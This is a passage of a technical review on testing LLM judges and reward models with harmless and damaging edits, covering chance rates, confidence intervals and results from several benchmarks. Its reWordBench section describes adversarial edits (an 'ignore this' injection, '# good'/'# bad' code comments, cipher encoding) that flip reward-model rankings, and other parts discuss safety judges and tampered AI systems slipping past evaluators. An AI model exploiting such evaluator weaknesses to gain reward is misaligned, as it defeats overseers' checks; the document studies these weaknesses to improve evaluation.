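Random variation can produce passes as well as violations. Write S₁ for the score of the original and S₂ for the score of the damaged copy. If the judge ignores the edit, S₁ and S₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, so a fall is exactly as likely as a rise. The probabilities of a fall, a rise and a tie add up to 1, which gives

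P(S₂ < S₁) = (1 − P(S₂ = S₁)) / 2.

A judge on a five-point scale might give a certain text 4 in 80% of runs, 3 in 10% and 5 in 10%. Two runs tie with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so even if the judge doesn't react to the edits, it passes 17% of strict directional tests by chance. If a judge scores in whole points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, two runs tie only about 6% of the time, so a judge that doesn't react to the edits passes 47% of the tests.

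The number of distinct values a judge uses matters more than the scale it is given. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. At that tie rate, the chance of a lucky pass is 16.5%, about the same as for the five-point judge.

A detection rate therefore means little without the chance rate c. Suppose a judge notices a share q of the edits and always lowers the score for those, and it ignores the rest. Its detection rate is then q + (1 − q)c, so

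q = (detection rate − c) / (1 − c).

A detection rate of 60% implies that the judge noticed 52% of the edits if c is 17%, but only 25% if c is 47%.

The formula for c assumes that the tester scores both texts the same way. If the tester averages five runs of the original but scores the edited copy only once, the five-point judge's chance rate rises from 17% to 33%. For example, if the original gets four 4s and one 5, its mean is 4.2, so the judge's usual score of 4 for the edited copy counts as a fall.

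### Placebo edits and identical copies

Testers can also measure the chance rate directly by submitting an identical copy of the original in place of the damaged version and counting how often the score falls. This measures random variation alone. Using a placebo edit instead, which is a harmless change of similar size in the same place as the damaging one, such as "drew" to "attracted", also measures any reaction to the text having changed at all.

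Suppose a judge lowers its score for 60% of damaging edits, 45% of placebos (harmless edits) and 20% of identical copies. The effect of the damage itself is 15 percentage points, the difference between damaging edits and placebos. Comparing damaging edits with identical copies gives 40 points, but 25 of those also appear with placebos. Placebos need the same checks as other edits, because a placebo that accidentally does harm makes the judge look less sensitive than it is.

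The two comparison rates can differ a lot. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to two candidates written by the same model. Verdicts moved towards the side that the label favored, which repeated runs without labels could not have revealed. The shift was 0.42 for Gemma and Zephyr and 0.49 for Mistral, on an index where 0 means no effect.

For judges that compare two answers, the tester can present the same answer twice and expect a tie. Usami and colleagues did this with 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with preferred and rejected answers. Each judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy and with a rejected answer of similar length, under a neutral and a strict grading prompt. Two Qwen models never preferred one identical copy over the other under either prompt.

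Zero out of 102 doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, a judge gets through n independent tests without a false preference with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 2.9% for 102 tests. This was below the study's limit of 5%. A later run with gpt-oss-120b produced 2 false preferences in 102 under the neutral prompt. The observed rate was only 2%, but the upper bound was 6%, so the judge did not qualify. That result shows too little evidence of reliability, not a proven fault.

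Because a judge that always declares a tie would pass this test, Usami and colleagues also required the judge to choose the preferred answer over the rejected one, with a lower confidence bound of at least 75% on its success rate. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 82% of these comparisons under the neutral prompt but only 59% under the strict one, mainly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. In a 485-question extension, another Qwen model had no false preferences and passed both requirements under both prompts. Under the strict prompt, however, it agreed with the benchmark in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions.

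The false-preference rate on identical answers also depends on their content. Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical ordinary text, but it chose a winner in all 40 comparisons of empty answers and all 40 of answers containing only spaces. Pooling the three groups gives a false-preference rate of 67%, even though the rate was 0% for ordinary text and 100% for each of the other two groups.

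### Three rates to report together

A useful report of a judge test includes these rates, all with the same threshold for a change:

- The repeat flip rate is the share of repeated scorings of unedited items that differ by more than ε.
- The invariance violation rate is the share of valid harmless edits after which the score changes by more than ε.
- The detection rate is the share of valid damaging edits after which the score falls by more than m, with m equal to ε.

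If m equals ε, the chance detection rate is half the repeat flip rate, because a large change is as likely to be a rise as a fall. The table's last two columns compare the mismatched thresholds in Hassell and colleagues' demonstration, which counts any fall as a detection, with matching thresholds. The four judges are invented, the scale has 100 points, and ε = 10. "Noisy" means a standard deviation of 5 points.

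| Invented judge | Repeat flip rate | Invariance violation rate | Detection rate, any fall | Detection rate, fall of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 70 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy, ignores every edit | 14% | 14% | 47% | 7% |
| Not noisy, takes off 20 points for any edit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy, takes off 20 points for damage only | 14% | 14% | over 99% | 91% |

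Only the last judge is useful, but it has the same invariance violation rate as the noisy judge that ignores every edit, and its detection rate is no better than that of the judge that marks down every edit. With the looser threshold, the judge that ignores edits appears to detect nearly half the damage, and 86% of its scores count as unchanged after harmless edits.

The repeat flip rate shows how much of the invariance violation rate is noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) subtracts the first rate from the second to get an excess flip rate. The judges in the study read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it complied with a written safety policy. The researchers ran each unedited prompt three times at temperature 0, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed. The excess flip rate was up to 9.1%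 for four small commercial models, while a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess. The study also compared strict and lenient versions of the policy to confirm that the judges read it at all.

Other reliability figures also need a comparison value. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient from educational testing, for a judge that marked responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The result was 0.52, which looks poor, but an error-free scorer would have got the same value on those responses.

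### What 14 passes in 16 can show

Suppose a judge lowers its score for 14 of 16 damaged answers, or 87.5%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p̂ from n independent tests, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 64% to 97%. The same pass rate in 64 tests, 56 passes, would give 77% to 94%.

Even with only sixteen tests, luck is a poor explanation for 14 passes. A judge with a 47% chance of passing each test by luck would pass 14 or more only about one time in a thousand. But the result isn't precise enough to distinguish a judge that detects two thirds of errors from one that detects nearly all of them.

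Even this interval is too narrow if the 16 tests come from four answers with four edits each, because results from the same answer tend to agree. Some answers make every error easy to spot, and all four comparisons may also share one baseline score. If that score happens to be high, all four edits seem to lower it. A judge whose scores are random and unaffected by the edits, on a scale fine enough to make ties rare, would pass four independent tests with probability (1/2)⁴, about 6%. With a shared baseline, it passes all four whenever the original's score is the highest of five random draws, which happens 20% of the time.

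With g edits per item and a correlation ρ between the results for the same item, n tests give about as much information as n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 16 tests, g = 4 and ρ = 0.6, that is fewer than six. The usual solution is a bootstrap by item, which Weng and colleagues use. The tester draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the edits of each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap needs far more than the four items in this example to work well.

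Running the same tests again adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B vote several times on each item of a difficult benchmark. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because the model mostly repeated its errors. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97.

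### Many relations, some violations by chance

If a judge satisfies all 40 relations in a suite but each statistical test has a 5% false-positive rate, the tester should expect two apparent violations on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Holm's method corrects for running several tests. With k tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons between neighboring model versions or sizes, and only two differences remained significant. Usami and colleagues applied it to their four identical-copy tests. If a judge's true false-preference rate were 5%, the probability of no false preferences in 102 comparisons would be 0.95¹⁰², or 0.53%. Holm's method multiplies this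 by four, giving 2.1%, which is still below 5%.

The rule for grouping results also matters. Ludwick and Hsiao run each scorer once per input and count a recipe as having found a fault if at least one of its valid cases violates the relation. SANE has 77 validated recipes, each with six to ten valid cases, and 31 of them found a fault. If random variation exceeded the tolerance in 5% of cases, independently, chance alone would flag between 20 and 31 of the 77 recipes. At 1%, it would flag between 5 and 7. The 31 therefore can't be interpreted without each scorer's repeat flip rate.

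A tester can check a suspicious relation by running it again on new items, since a chance violation rarely survives a second sample.

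## What the tests have found in LLM judges

Every study described here found that LLM judges overlook errors, but the miss rates range from under 5% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the judges. The rest comes from differences in the edits, the grading prompts and the rule for counting a miss, so the miss rate alone isn't a reliable measure of how good a judge is.

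### FBI and the judges of 2024

The largest early study is FBI, a benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce 22 kinds of error, from misspellings to wrong formulas. After 17 graduate students vetted the rewrites, the set had 2,400 answers. Of these, 1,884 contain an error that should lower the score, and 516 contain only harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

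The study tested five judges: GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates are of historical interest. GPT-4-Turbo missed the fewest errors when the judges had no reference answer, although it had written both the originals and the errors.

The table gives its results as percentages. For single answers, a miss means the score didn't fall. For pairs, it means the judge didn't choose the original in both orders. With the original as a reference, it means the damaged answer got full marks.

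| Grading prompt | Missed: long-form writing | Missed: facts | Missed: instructions | Missed: reasoning | Harmless edits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Explanation and score | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Explanation and score, with a rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Pair, with explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
| Pair, with a named quality and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
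| Single answer with a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

GPT-4-Turbo was best at detecting reasoning errors, most of which were mistakes in arithmetic, units or formulas. In 97 solutions, the edit changed only the final answer and left the correct working in place. When prompted for an explanation and a score, GPT-4-Turbo missed 44% of these errors, compared with 23% of errors in the calculations. This is surprising because almost any rubric would penalize a wrong final answer.

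It also missed 80% of misspellings and 64% of deleted facts, but only 10% of the edits that made an answer incoherent. The misspellings may have been too minor to lower the score by a point. The missed deletions are more worrying because the students had kept only deletions that made an answer incorrect or incomplete.

The edits in one category may not have made the answers worse. They were meant to damage 81 answers by adding an incorrect assumption about what the user wanted. When GPT-4-Turbo compared these answers with the originals, given a named quality to judge and rules for judging it, it chose the edited version 65 times and the original twice. A judge that had only missed the assumption would have declared ties. Either GPT-4-Turbo favors answers that assume more about a request, or many of the edits made the answers more specific and arguably better. On the same 81 pairs, Gemini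 1.5 Pro split almost evenly, choosing the original 25 times and the edited answer 20 times. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading the pairs.

The pairwise results also combine failures to detect errors with sensitivity to answer order. In about half of GPT-4-Turbo's misses with the same prompt, its verdict changed when the answers were swapped. It may have detected some of these errors in one order but not the other.

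### Fewer misses or fewer overreactions

Adding a rubric made GPT-4-Turbo miss more errors in all four abilities. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that it performs better with simpler prompts. But with the rubric, its score stayed the same after 96% of harmless edits, up from 71% without it.

Comparing the two rates gives a different picture. Without the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 51% of all damaged answers and changed it for 29% of harmless edits, a gap of 22 percentage points. With the rubric, the figures were 33% and 4%, a gap of 29 points. By this measure, the rubric made its reactions slightly more selective. (The comparison is rough, because some of the changes after harmless edits may have been rises.)

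The three-point scale of the rubric prompts probably explains part of this pattern, but not all of it, because most of the misses remained with a five-point scale.

The reference-guided results show the same problem in a more extreme form. Llama 3 70B appeared to catch nearly every error because it rarely gave full marks even to harmless rewrites. It gave full marks to about 3% of damaged answers and 13% of harmless rewrites, a difference of 10 points. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 21% of damaged answers, but its difference was 42 points.

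The scorer that always returns 7 would have had a miss rate of zero on this test, because it never gives full marks.

### Errors that appear only in the explanation

GPT-4-Turbo scored some damaged answers the same as the originals. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations for those scores to count the errors that the judge had mentioned but not penalized. With the basic prompt, 140 of 904 explanations (about 15%) mentioned a mistake.

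With the basic prompt, the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake for 8% of the factual errors it missed in its score. When the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to grade factual answers for hallucination, that share rose to 31%, but the judge also missed more errors in its scores. The instruction seems to have helped it find errors without making it deduct points for them.

GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not specifically the inserted one, so these counts may be too high. A developer who reads the explanations as well as the scores will catch some of the errors that the scores miss, but even if the counts are accurate, most of the explanations in these cases mention no problem.

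### Newer judges of text

Hassell and colleagues tested three more recent judges with MAWILE: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small open model Gemma 3 4B. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, chose between two web-search answers from Search Arena, and marked solutions to GSM8K school maths problems as correct or incorrect.

Each range in the table covers two sets of edits, one written by Qwen3.8-Max and the other by Kimi K3. All figures are percentages. Accuracy is agreement with the dataset's labels. Search Arena has no detection rates because MAWILE doesn't use directional tests for pairwise judges.

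| Task and judge | Accuracy | Repeat flip rate | Changed after harmless edits | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6–56.0 | 2.3–3.2 | 5.7–6.0 | 62.9–65.4 |
| MT-Bench: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0–59.1 | 4.0–5.3 | 11.7–12.2 | 65.4–68.9 |
| MT-Bench: Gemma 3 4B | 49.6–51.2 | 0.1–0.5 | 2.4–2.8 | 47.4–53.0 |
| Search Arena: GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0–62.0 | 5.2–5.3 | 10.5 | none |
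| Search Arena: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1–66.1 | 1.6–2.6 | 8.1–8.6 | none |
| Search Arena: Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 13.8–16.0 | none |
| GSM8K: GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 41.1–54.9 |
| GSM8K: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.6 | 48.6–67.6 |
| GSM8K: Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8 | 0.4–0.7 | 3.6–3.9 | 9.2–10.0 |

On GSM8K, all three judges agreed with the labels at least 90% of the time, but their detection rates ranged from 9% to 68%. Gemma changed its verdict after only about one in ten damaging edits. Repeated runs almost never disagreed, so random variation doesn't explain this.

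One possible explanation is that accuracy on GSM8K mostly measures whether a judge recognizes a correct final number, while the damaging edits affect other things. The damaging edits in MAWILE's catalogue include breaking a required format, adding an unsupported claim, and adding a requirement that the solution doesn't meet. For example, if a solution correctly concludes that a shop sold 18 cakes, an edit might add that cakes are the shop's most popular product. The maths is still right, and the judge's task was to decide whether the answer and its reasoning are correct, so "correct" would be a fair verdict.

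The low detection rates may therefore partly reflect false alarms, and the aggregate figures don't show how many. Results for each kind of edit would help, because a judge could reasonably pass a solution with an irrelevant extra claim but not a refusal to answer. The gap between judges is easier to interpret, since all of them were tested on the same edits. If those edits include even a moderate share of real reasoning errors, Gemma missed most of them.

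The same doubt applies to a demonstration on 250 MT-Bench items, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to detect any of the edits that broke a format requirement. The rubric covered the depth of the response, but an edit can break a user's formatting request without changing depth. The unchanged scores were therefore correct unless the rubric also had a criterion for format or for following instructions in general, in which case the judge missed an obvious fault.

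A detection rate of exactly zero is also odd. The demonstration counted any fall in the score as a detection, so random variation alone should have produced a few detections. Perhaps few of these edits passed validation.

The clearest fault in the demonstration came from reordering the rubric. DeepSeek's score changed by more than one point in 15.9% of cases when the criteria were reordered, compared with 4.0% when nothing changed. One item's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The order of independent criteria should not affect an answer's score, so this violation is unlikely to come from a flaw in the test. The result covers only one judge, though, and other orders might have had larger or smaller effects.

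A judge that gives consistent verdicts on repeated runs may still change them after harmless edits, as the table also shows. On Search Arena, Gemma gave a different verdict in at most 0.4% of repeated runs but changed its verdict after 14–16% of harmless edits. On MT-Bench, it was the steadiest of the three judges under harmless edits, so testing it only there would not have revealed its sensitivity on pairs.

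### The Judge Reliability Harness and its small samples

*Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library from the research organization RAND, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on Persuade, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, and on the safety benchmarks HarmBench and FORTRESS. The paper reports that changes in layout reduced the judges' performance more than changes in wording did.

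The harness compares a judge's score for the edited text with a target label, not with the judge's score for the original, and reports the percentage of matches. The result therefore depends on both the judge's accuracy and its consistency. Suppose an essay has a label of 4 and the judge gives the original a 3. If extra blank lines leave the score at 3, the judge satisfies the invariance relation but fails the harness's test. If the blank lines raise the score to 4, the judge violates the relation but passes the test.

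Fortunately, the harness also scores unedited duplicates, which provide a baseline. The table shows the average percentage of matches over the four judges.

| Version of the text | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited duplicate | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indented lines | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
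| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

The judges' scores matched the labels of unedited essays 37.5% of the time. The match rate was higher after two of the three layout edits, so most of the apparent fragility is ordinary disagreement with the labels. It was highest after paraphrasing, at 60%. If both tests used the same essays, paraphrasing must have changed some scores that didn't match the label into ones that did. An invariance test would have counted those changes as violations.

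The average distance from the label gives a slightly different result. It was 1.3 points for essays with altered blank lines and about 0.8 for unedited ones, while the other two layout edits brought scores closer to the labels. Blank lines may therefore have a real effect on essay scores, but the results don't show one for layout in general.

Safety judges decide whether a response breaks a content policy, and blank lines and indentation shouldn't affect that decision. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered the match rate by 7 to 18 points compared with unedited responses. On FORTRESS, they lowered it by 1 to 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by 26. Harmless style changes may well affect safety verdicts, but the paper's general claim that layout matters more than wording fits only the HarmBench results.

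The samples are too small to support further conclusions. The paper reports using ten items for each of these benchmarks, so one verdict can change a judge's result by 10 percentage points. (The HarmBench results are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that benchmark had 15 items.) A result of four matches out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%. Averaging the four judges reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because they all graded the same items.

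The judges also graded the edited AgentHarm transcripts, 16 worsened and 16 improved. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each recognized 14 of the 16 worsened transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, recognized 11. On the improved transcripts, Gemini gave the intended verdict for 12, and the other three judges each did so for 15.

The paper interprets this as two different weaknesses, with Opus missing subtle violations and Gemini flagging transcripts that have nothing wrong with them. That may be right, but each claim rests on a difference of three transcripts. The confidence interval for 11 out of 16 is 44% to 86%, and for 14 out of 16 it is 64% to 97%, so the two overlap widely.

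### Judges that look at images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and developers use them to grade image descriptions and generated pictures. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) extended FBI's approach to these judges. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 edited outputs covering 40 kinds of change. An edit might replace a dalmatian with a labrador in a caption, turn a red car blue in a picture, or make a pictured shadow point towards the light.

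Gemini models produced the originals and the edits. Human annotators checked every case and rejected errors that were too obvious, so the miss rates apply to subtle errors. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

When they graded single outputs with a simple prompt, the judges missed 32–44% of the errors in text about images and 46–55% of those in generated images. In the generated images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to detect. The judges missed considerably fewer errors when they compared the original directly with the damaged copy. When they also had a list of qualities to compare, they missed 12–16% in text and 18–26% in images. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise comparison with such a list.

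Their results for harmless edits make this advice less convincing. The next table shows how often each judge's score changed when it graded single outputs with the simple prompt.

| Judge | Text: after damage | Text: after a harmless edit | Images: after damage | Images: after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 57% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 52% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 57% | 47% | 36% |
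| Qwen3.5 | 59% | 50% | 45% | 32% |

Claude's scores for text changed almost as often after harmless edits as after damaging ones, so a change in its score is weak evidence that an edit damaged the text. For the other judges, the two rates differed by 4 to 14 points.

Listing separate qualities didn't solve this. It lowered Claude's miss rate on text from 42% to 25%, but raised the share of harmless edits that changed its scores by the same 17 points, from 57% to 74%. The counting rule contributes to both changes. A judge that gives several scores passes a damage test if any relevant score changes, and with more scores, at least one is more likely to change, even through random variation.

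In pairwise comparison, a judge should declare a tie after a harmless edit. With the list of qualities, the four judges treated the two versions as equally good in only 12–22% of the text cases and 11–19% of the image cases. Part of the improvement in detection may therefore come from judges nearly always picking a winner. If they usually preferred the original even when the edit was harmless, they were detecting traces of editing rather than loss of quality.

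Some of these reactions may be justified, though. The harmless group includes edits that were meant to cause damage but that annotators decided not to penalize, and a careful judge could reasonably disagree with some of those decisions. Repeated runs on unedited outputs would show how much of the change was random, particularly for models that don't allow a temperature of 0.

The reference-guided test also had a problem, because the reference was the original from which the damaged copy was made, so a judge could look for any difference between the two. When Khan and colleagues generated new references, Gemini's miss rate for text rose from 15% to 19%, as expected if it had partly relied on matching words. For images, however, Gemini's miss rate fell from 22% to 16% and Qwen's from 28% to 17%. Perhaps a correct but visibly different picture made the judges check the content instead of the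 overall resemblance.

More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help either. It reduced misses when judges graded single texts, but for single images a medium reasoning setting worked better than a high one. In pairwise comparison, low or medium reasoning settings gave the best results for both texts and images.

### Whether stronger judges miss less

The results from Hassell and colleagues support the expectation that more capable models find more errors. On MT-Bench and GSM8K, with either set of edits, DeepSeek ranked first in both accuracy and damage detection, GPT-5.6 Luna second, and Gemma last. But the study had only three judges, and DeepSeek's lead over Luna in detection on MT-Bench was just 3 points. DeepSeek's scores also varied more between repeated runs, which makes chance drops in score more likely. The results more firmly show that Gemma, a very small model, did worse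 than the two larger ones.

General ability predicts how well a model judges less reliably when the models are closer in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 often ranks near the top of general leaderboards, but Khan and colleagues found that it missed more errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in most of their settings. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest or nearly the highest average on every benchmark, although it was the cheapest judge. The samples were so small that its lead proves little, but the results don't support the idea that more expensive judges are better.

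Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, report that stronger evaluators do worse at grading the outputs of deployed AI systems that have been tampered with. Such a system consists of a model and its instructions, tools, documents and supporting software, and tampering means changing one of these parts without authorization. A rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the outputs from tampered systems, the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%.

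These acceptances may be correct. The researchers designed the tampering to keep the outputs correct, and a judge of quality should accept a correct answer whatever system produced it. For example, replacing one software library with another may not change a single word of the output. The score relation for such a case is invariance, so a lower score would violate it. Su and colleagues also prove that no evaluator can detect tampering from the outputs if the tampering leaves them unchanged. They propose checking the identity of the system's parts directly.

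Acceptance rates for untouched systems were 97.6% for the rules, 99.9% for Qwen and 99.7% for GPT-5-nano, so both language models were more lenient with all outputs. Tampering lowered acceptance by 9.0, 10.6 and 5.6 points respectively, but the drop did not shrink steadily as the judges got stronger. When the researchers asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54% of the outputs from untouched systems and a slightly smaller share of those from the tampered systems they report.

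One kind of tampering altered the finished text, so it could make the output worse. The rules accepted 62% of these outputs and GPT-5-nano accepted 77%. This is the study's best evidence that a stronger evaluator can overlook more, though the rules may have rejected some acceptable answers for not following a fixed pattern. GPT-5-nano is a small commercial model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest judges available.

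A much weaker model will probably miss more errors in the answer itself. A developer can't infer how leading models rank from price or a general leaderboard, and has to test them on the task.

### Repair by prompting

If a judge repeatedly misses certain kinds of error, the easiest fix is to tell it what to look for. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, tried this at IBM with judges of programs in COBOL, an old business language that many large organizations still use. Experts studied the judges' mistakes and found that the judges often failed to notice when something was missing, such as a check that a file had opened correctly. Judges in FBI had similar trouble with deleted facts. The COBOL judges also struggled when a fault depended on several lines of code that were far apart.

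The team then wrote a simple program that searches code for more than 30 known faults. When it finds one, it adds a short hint to the judge's prompt. The test set had 100 new programs, each with several deliberate errors that experts had confirmed. Four judges found about 45–63% of the errors without hints and 48–74% with them. The best result, 74.1%, came from gpt-oss-120b with a prompt that told it to address each hint in detail. Attaching the hints to the existing prompt worked less well.

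These percentages are shares of an estimated total, because Fandina and colleagues didn't know how many errors the programs contained. They added the errors found by the checking program to those found by the judge without hints, counting shared ones once. If the checker finds 6 errors in a program and the judge finds 5, with 2 in common, the estimated total is 9. The total leaves out errors that neither of them found, which makes the detection rates look too high. It would also include any fault the judge reported that didn't exist.

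Most of the improvement came from errors that the checker had already found. The two best judges confirmed more than 90% of these after reading the hints, which is unsurprising because the hints named them. The judge can add a useful explanation, but a developer who only needs the errors could read the checker's list. All the test programs contained errors, so the study doesn't show how judges respond to correct code. A simple way to detect a judge that accepts every hint would be to attach a false hint to a correct program and require the score to stay the same.

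The hints may also have made the judges miss other issues. Only 45–70% of the issues that the judges had reported without hints appeared again in their explanations with hints. Fandina and colleagues suggest that the judges gave less weight to problems that the hints didn't mention, but part of the loss could be random, because a judge may list different issues when it reads the same program twice. Running the judges again without hints and counting how many of the original issues return would help separate the two explanations. If 70% returned, random variation would account for the best judge's whole loss, but if 95% did, the hints would have made the judges miss some issues while helping them find others.

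## What the tests have found in reward models, and how training can respond

Developers can repair an LLM judge by rewording its instructions, but most reward models have no instructions, so developers usually have to retrain them to correct a fault. If a score relation is wrong, training on it teaches the model the tester's mistake, which does more harm than a false alarm.

### How reward models differ from judges

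Rewards have no fixed scale, since the Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Testers therefore mostly check how a model ranks responses within a prompt. But some developers also use rewards to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts, and a ranking test can miss faults that affect this filtering. For six reward models, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each reward the average reward of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This leaves rankings within a prompt unchanged. Yet when the top 30% of 1,512 responses were kept, their average human rating was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than with the original rewards. The differences in average reward between prompts evidently carried useful information.

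Most reward models also compute a score directly instead of sampling words, so their scores have very little random variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, the new and old rewards correlated at 0.9996 or more. This means random differences were at most about 3% of the rewards' standard deviation. A flipped ranking is therefore rarely due to noise unless the two responses had almost the same reward.

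The most important difference is that developers train a language model, called the policy, to earn high rewards. A fault in the reward model that affects few ordinary responses can therefore come to affect most of the policy's responses.

### reWordBench

The items in RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, each pair a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Wu and colleagues applied 28 edits to them and counted how often a model still ranked the preferred response higher. They compared rankings, not raw scores, because some edits may fairly lower a score. The edits fall into three groups:

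- Nine controlled edits follow fixed templates, such as adding a random Twitter handle or encoding the prompt in a letter-shift cipher.
- Ten naturalistic edits imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typos, or a translation into Spanish and back.
- Nine targeted edits apply only to code, maths or safety items.

The study tested seven classifier reward models, which output a number, and three generative ones, which read both responses and pick one. All ten were among the leaders on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows the best and worst changes in accuracy among them for some of the edits.

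| Edit | Best change (points) | Worst change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the texts | +4 | −2 |
| One word deleted from each text | +1 | −4 |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | −5 | −64 |
| Preferred response copied above the prompt, with a request to ignore it | −3 | −43 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | +22 | −20 |
| "# bad" after every line of the right program, "# good" after every line of the wrong one | −35 | −86 |
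| Each program followed by the other one | −17 | −78 |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | +1 | −23 |

The comments in the code don't run, so a reviewer might find them odd but wouldn't prefer a broken program because of them. The smallest model's accuracy nevertheless fell from 96% to 10%, so its ranking nearly always matched the labels. Appending the other program clearly shouldn't change the ranking either, because code after the final return statement never runs. After this edit, both responses contain the same two pieces of code in opposite orders. A model that ignored the order would score about 50%, but Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 15%, so it mostly ranked the responses by the code that came last.

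Other drops are harder to attribute to flaws in the models. One edit adds the preferred response to the prompt, with a request to ignore it. Only the preferred response then repeats text that the user wanted ignored, and a reader could reasonably mark it down for that, so the edit isn't neutral between the two responses. Another edit puts the prompt in a cipher that shifts letters by two places, but the explanation in the published example gives the shift as 13. One model's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% on this edit, and the wrong explanation may account for part of the drop.

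Accuracy can also understate the number of violations, because pairs that go from wrong to right cancel out pairs that go from right to wrong. Adding "# bad" to both programs raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 70% to 91%, so at least a fifth of its rankings must have changed, and every change violates the ranking relation.

The models' ranking matters as much as the size of the drops to developers who choose models by benchmark score. The classifier with the highest accuracy on unedited items no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 edits.

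### The format swap

In one maths item, the task is to find angle B of a triangle whose corners all lie on a circle, where side AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. In the preferred solution, the angle at C must be 90°, so B = 180 − (14 + 90) = 76°. The rejected solution uses the correct rule, that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, but applies it to B instead of C and gives 90°.

In every maths item in RewardBench, the right solution puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". A program that simply picked the solution with the box would score 100% on these items. The box is a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data without making it right. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, which would reduce the same program's score to 0%.

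Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from over 95% to 73%. A rough calculation shows how much the shortcut could have contributed. Suppose the format alone decides a share f of the items, and the model judges the rest on the mathematics with accuracy a. Then

f + (1 − f)a = 0.95 and (1 − f)a = 0.73,

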